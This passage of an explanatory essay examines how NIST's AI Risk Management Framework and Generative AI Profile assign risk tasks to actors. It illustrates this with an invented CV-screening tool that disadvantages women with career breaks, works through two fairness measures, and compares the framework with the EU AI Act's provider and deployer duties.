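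The government's case rests on free speech and truth. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the administration's view is that AI systems, especially in education, work and the media, should reflect objective truth and not ideological agendas. The plan's term for what it opposes is "social engineering agendas". FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that a senior official named DEI as the "main" target of a related effort to limit federal contracts to AI developers without an ideological slant. The official was not speaking about NIST's framework.

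Built In's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Is Here, And It's About What You'd Expect* calls the deletions "paradoxical" in a programme for free speech. Lima-Strong expected the plan's proposals to provoke digital rights groups, which have long argued that the federal government should not police speech online. This objection is stronger against the contracting rules than against the revision. The framework is the government's own voluntary guidance, and editing it doesn't stop a company from hiring or consulting whomever it likes.

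But the government's reasons don't fit the wording very well either. They concern what AI systems tell people, whereas GOVERN 3 and the AI Design list concern who helps to build and oversee those systems. NIST justifies diverse teams on practical grounds, saying that they share ideas more openly and expose hidden assumptions about a technology. It cites no evidence for this claim, so the claim can be disputed, but arguments about whether AI output is truthful are not relevant to it.

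The September 2026 order on "super intelligence" may lead to a second change of wording, from "AI actors" to "SI actors", which would not change who the actors are. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have been slow to adapt and that some still used "AI" in December. NIST last updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The page has the new title but lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

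Deleting references to DEI, as the White House plan proposes, could change the AI Design list in Appendix A. NIST can keep "members of impacted communities", which is a separate entry that does not mention DEI. Accessibility experts are more likely to be dropped because the list names them in the same phrase as DEI, although the plan does not name accessibility. If NIST strikes the whole phrase, the list will no longer mention the specialists most likely to notice that a blind applicant cannot use the system.

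## How risk tasks are assigned to the actors

Appendix A describes kinds of work, but the risk tasks come from the Core. Most of the 72 subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describe a result but don't specify who must produce it. Under MEASURE 2.11, for example, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", but the developer, the buyer or an outside auditor could do the evaluation.

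In a second step, set out in three subcategories, the organisation names the people responsible. Under GOVERN 2.1, it documents who maps, measures and manages risks, and makes this clear to everyone in the organisation. Under GOVERN 3.2, it defines the responsibilities of people who work with or oversee an AI system. Under MANAGE 2.4, it assigns responsibility for replacing or switching off a system whose behaviour no longer fits its intended use. NIST adds that the people chosen should be "appropriate", trained and empowered, and leaves the organisation to judge whether they are.

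A few subcategories do name specific actors. Under GOVERN 4.2, the teams that design, develop, deploy, evaluate and use the technology document its risks. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessors who were not front-line developers. The most important is GOVERN 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A chief executive can have an analyst run the tests but remains responsible for the decision to launch.

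### Labels in the Playbook and the Profile

The Playbook's entries for GOVERN 1.1 to 1.6, in NIST's *Govern*, offer little help with matching outcomes to task groups. They mention AI actors but don't link each subcategory to a group from Appendix A. Their suggested actions mostly leave the organisation to choose people itself. For instance, NIST suggests that it make a specific person or team responsible for its inventory of AI systems and decide who checks whether its risk management works. NIST also suggests that staff put their contact details on the documents they produce, so that others can find them during an incident.

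NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the Core to systems that produce text, images and other content. It suggests actions for 49 of the 72 subcategories and lists the relevant actors under each of those 49. The table shows how often each actor appears in these lists.

| Task group or other actor | Subcategories (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Operation and Monitoring | 31 |
| AI Deployment | 30 |
| TEVV | 20 |
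| Domain Experts | 17 |
| AI Impact Assessment | 15 |
| End users | 13 |
| Governance and Oversight | 12 |
| AI Development | 11 |
| Affected individuals and communities | 10 |
| AI Design | 8 |
| Human Factors | 5 |
| Third-party entities | 5 |
| Procurement | 2 |

These lines are more like shortlists of candidates than assignments. Ten subcategories list a single actor, but MAP 5.2 and MEASURE 1.3 list eight each, and the average is between three and four per subcategory. NIST says that not every actor listed will be relevant to every action, and that organisations should work out which ones are.

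Deployment and operation appear far more often than design and development. This fits NIST's view that risk depends on use, but the Profile's scope is probably another reason. Its public working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, the origin of content, and the disclosure of incidents. Procurement appears only twice, even though the Profile has long lists of things to check in a supplier's contract. The Profile omits 23 subcategories, including GOVERN 2.3, so it suggests no actions for the Core's clearest assignment of responsibility.

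Some of the actor labels are puzzling. MAP 2.2 lists only end users, but one of its actions is to document how the system relies on upstream data sources, which an ordinary user cannot do. The label may mean that end users need the information. MAP 1.1, which covers the system's intended purpose and setting, lists only AI Deployment, although Appendix A puts the system's concept and objectives under AI Design. An organisation that assigned work by these labels would therefore give some tasks to people who cannot do them.

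### An illustration: a CV-screening tool

In an invented example, an employer that receives thousands of job applications buys a tool that scores CVs. A software vendor built the tool on a language model from a third firm. The tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, which hurts women more than men because more women take time off to care for children. In the Playbook, NIST calls this disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group with a protected trait.

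Under Govern, the employer's executives take responsibility for the decision to use the tool, and its lawyer identifies the discrimination laws that apply. The head of recruitment becomes the tool's owner. The procurement manager negotiates the contract, and NIST suggests including clauses that let the buyer evaluate the vendor's processes. The contract should also specify who is liable for incidents and for changes to the system over time, and require the vendor to disclose serious incidents.

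The vendor's representatives in procurement may not be able to answer the employer's questions. The Center for Inclusive Change listed the typical participants in procurement in its proposed revision of the lifecycle. The buyer's side included engineers, lawyers, domain experts and impact assessors. The supplier's side consisted of sales, marketing, implementation and finance staff, product managers and lawyers, with nobody whose main job is to test models. If the employer wants to know how the tool scores women with career breaks, it should ask for the vendor's testers to attend.

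Under Map, recruiters describe how they will use the scores and what could go wrong. The vendor tells them which language model the tool uses, what the score means and where it is unreliable. The employer tells the vendor what the jobs require. If a recruiter mentions that many good applicants have career breaks, the team can record unfair rejection as a risk and estimate its likelihood and severity under MAP 5.1. The executives then have enough information to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

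Under Measure, an analyst who did not develop the tool tests for the effect. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and recruiters read all 1,000 CVs without seeing the scores. They consider 200 of the men and 200 of the women qualified. The tool passes 150 men and 90 women, including 140 of the qualified men and 80 of the qualified women. NIST suggests several fairness measures for such a case, two of which give these results:

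- *Demographic parity* compares the share of each group that passes, which is 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women.
- *Equal opportunity* compares the share of qualified people who pass, which is 70 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women.

The second measure is more informative here because it shows that the tool rejected 120 qualified women and 60 qualified men. It also takes more work, because somebody has to read the rejected CVs. Both measures require the employer to know the applicants' sex. The lawyer has to stay involved because NIST warns that some techniques for reducing bias use demographic information in ways that may conflict with laws against intentional discrimination.

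The analyst passes the results to the head of recruitment and the executives, who choose a response under Manage. MANAGE 1.3 lists four options. The employer can mitigate the risk by having the vendor remove career gaps from the score, avoid it by dropping the tool, or accept it. It can also transfer the risk, for example with a contract that makes the vendor pay for any discrimination claims. A transfer protects the employer's budget but doesn't stop the tool from rejecting the same 120 women.

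Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", which here means the employer and its recruiters. The applicants are affected individuals and belong to neither group, so a team that follows the wording exactly could leave out the people most at risk. MANAGE 4.3 does include them, because the employer tells affected communities about errors, but this happens only after the harm has occurred.

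Under MANAGE 2.4, the head of recruitment needs the authority to switch off the tool if the employer keeps it. Someone also has to monitor the language model for changes, as MANAGE 3.2 suggests, because an update could bring the problem back after the vendor has fixed it.

### Where a rejected applicant can appeal

MEASURE 3.3 calls for a process through which end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. MANAGE 4.1 includes "appeal and override" in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment. In the example, the employer would run the process, since it made the decision and has the applicant's details. It could state in its rejection email that a tool scored the CV and give the address of a recruiter who can overturn the result. The recruiter would have to act before the employer fills the job, because a successful appeal after that would not help the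 applicant.

NIST also wants organisations to use this feedback when they evaluate the system. The employer should therefore tell the vendor how many applicants appealed, how many succeeded and why. These figures can reveal a fault, but the vendor can't tell from them how common it is, because many rejected applicants will never appeal and few will know that someone with a similar CV and no career break passed.

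The Profile is weakest on appeals. Under MEASURE 3.3, NIST suggests five actions, including impact studies, user research and focus groups, but none of them sets up an appeal process. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST tells organisations to set aside time and money for recourse. The Playbook is clearer. Under GOVERN 1.5, NIST suggests one mechanism for people to contest problematic outcomes and another for them to opt out. An employer that read only the Profile's entry for MEASURE 3.3 could complete all five actions without giving applicants a way to appeal.

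### What each firm cannot see

The example assumes that the three firms share what they know. NIST acknowledges that whoever runs one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the rest, and that later decisions and conditions can undermine the best intentions at an earlier stage. The main weakness of assigning tasks by role is therefore that a person can do an assigned task well and still miss the risk.

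The three firms might also measure the same risk differently. The developer of the language model might use Winogender Schemas, a bias benchmark named by NIST that consists of pairs of sentences differing only in the gender of a pronoun. A model could treat every pair alike and still mark down a CV with a two-year gap, because the benchmark doesn't test how it treats career breaks. The vendor might test the finished tool on CVs from another industry where career breaks are rare. The developer and vendor could both truthfully report little bias while the employer finds that 60 per cent of qualified women fail.

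Even after the employer finds the problem, it may not be able to trace the cause. The language model may have learned to associate career gaps with poor performance, the vendor may have told it to reward continuous employment, or the employer may have set the pass mark too high. NIST acknowledges in the Profile that a fault in a generative AI system can be hard to attribute to any one of its many outside components. The employer could test a different pass mark itself. To tell the other two causes apart, it would need access to the vendor's instructions and the underlying model, which it will have only if the contract provides for it.

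### Shared responsibility and binding duties

Critics can object that this leaves nobody accountable, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. NIST makes all AI actors jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is the right tool, and each firm in the example can point out that another could have prevented the rejections. NIST partly accepts this objection in the Playbook, where it warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command make risk management less effective.

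GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear roles "throughout the organization" but doesn't settle what a vendor owes an employer that uses its tool. That depends on the contract, and a small employer may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The usual defence is that voluntary guidance for every sector cannot fix duties, since a hospital that trains its own model, a start-up with four employees and an employer that rents a tool by the month divide the work differently, and NIST has no power to punish any of them. This is a good reason not to prescribe job titles, but a weaker one for saying so little about the division of work between firms. NIST could publish a default division that buyers and sellers could depart from when it didn't suit them.

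The European Union's AI Act is a general law that contains such a division. It treats software that filters job applications as high-risk and gives separate duties to the provider (here, the vendor) and the deployer (here, the employer). The provider must run a risk management process, examine its data for bias, write instructions and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. An applicant can ask the deployer to explain the tool's role in a decision. The developer of the language model also has duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on the model.

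Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to all but smaller firms. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

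The Act's detailed duties cover only listed kinds of system, whereas an organisation can apply the AI RMF to any AI system. A provider and a deployer can both meet their duties and still disagree about which of them caused a particular rejection, and the right to an explanation does not entitle the applicant to the job. But an applicant in the EU would know which firm to ask for an explanation, and a regulator could fine a firm that had not met its duties.

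### Whether any of this reduces harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026, about half of them in 2025. One of the 47 is NIST's Generative AI Profile. The researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further documents. They used a language model to classify each measure by the actor who would carry it out, the lifecycle stage, the risk it addresses and the risk management function it supports, and checked the model's work against human reviewers.

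An employer could use the database to find measures for deployers instead of reading 47 documents. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative left out frameworks that cover a single sector, so guidance written only for recruitment would be missing. It also warns that the database lists proposed measures and does not show which ones organisations use or how well they work. A measure may appear in 20 frameworks because it is effective, or because the groups that wrote them read one another's work.

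NIST still considers the division of responsibility unfinished. Its November 2026 report on AI incidents, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work, along with monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and helping model developers prepare for them. The employer in the example would need all of this to find out why its tool rejected so many women. When NIST announced the workshop behind the report, it invited developers, service providers, incident responders, academics, security professionals and officials, but did not mention the people harmed by incidents or groups that represent them.

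No one seems to have published a study of whether organisations that use the AI RMF cause less harm than those that do not. In 2023 NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work with the AI community. In its ARIA pilot, NIST tested chatbots and did not compare organisations that follow the framework with others.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Organisations choose whether to adopt the framework, and those that do may already have been more careful. They also choose which subcategories to follow, so two employers that both say they use the AI RMF may use it very differently. A fair test would compare similar employers before and after adoption and record which of the framework's outcomes each had achieved. It would also need a measure of harm, such as the share of qualified applicants each employer rejects. Most employers do not know this share because they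 do not review the CVs they have rejected.
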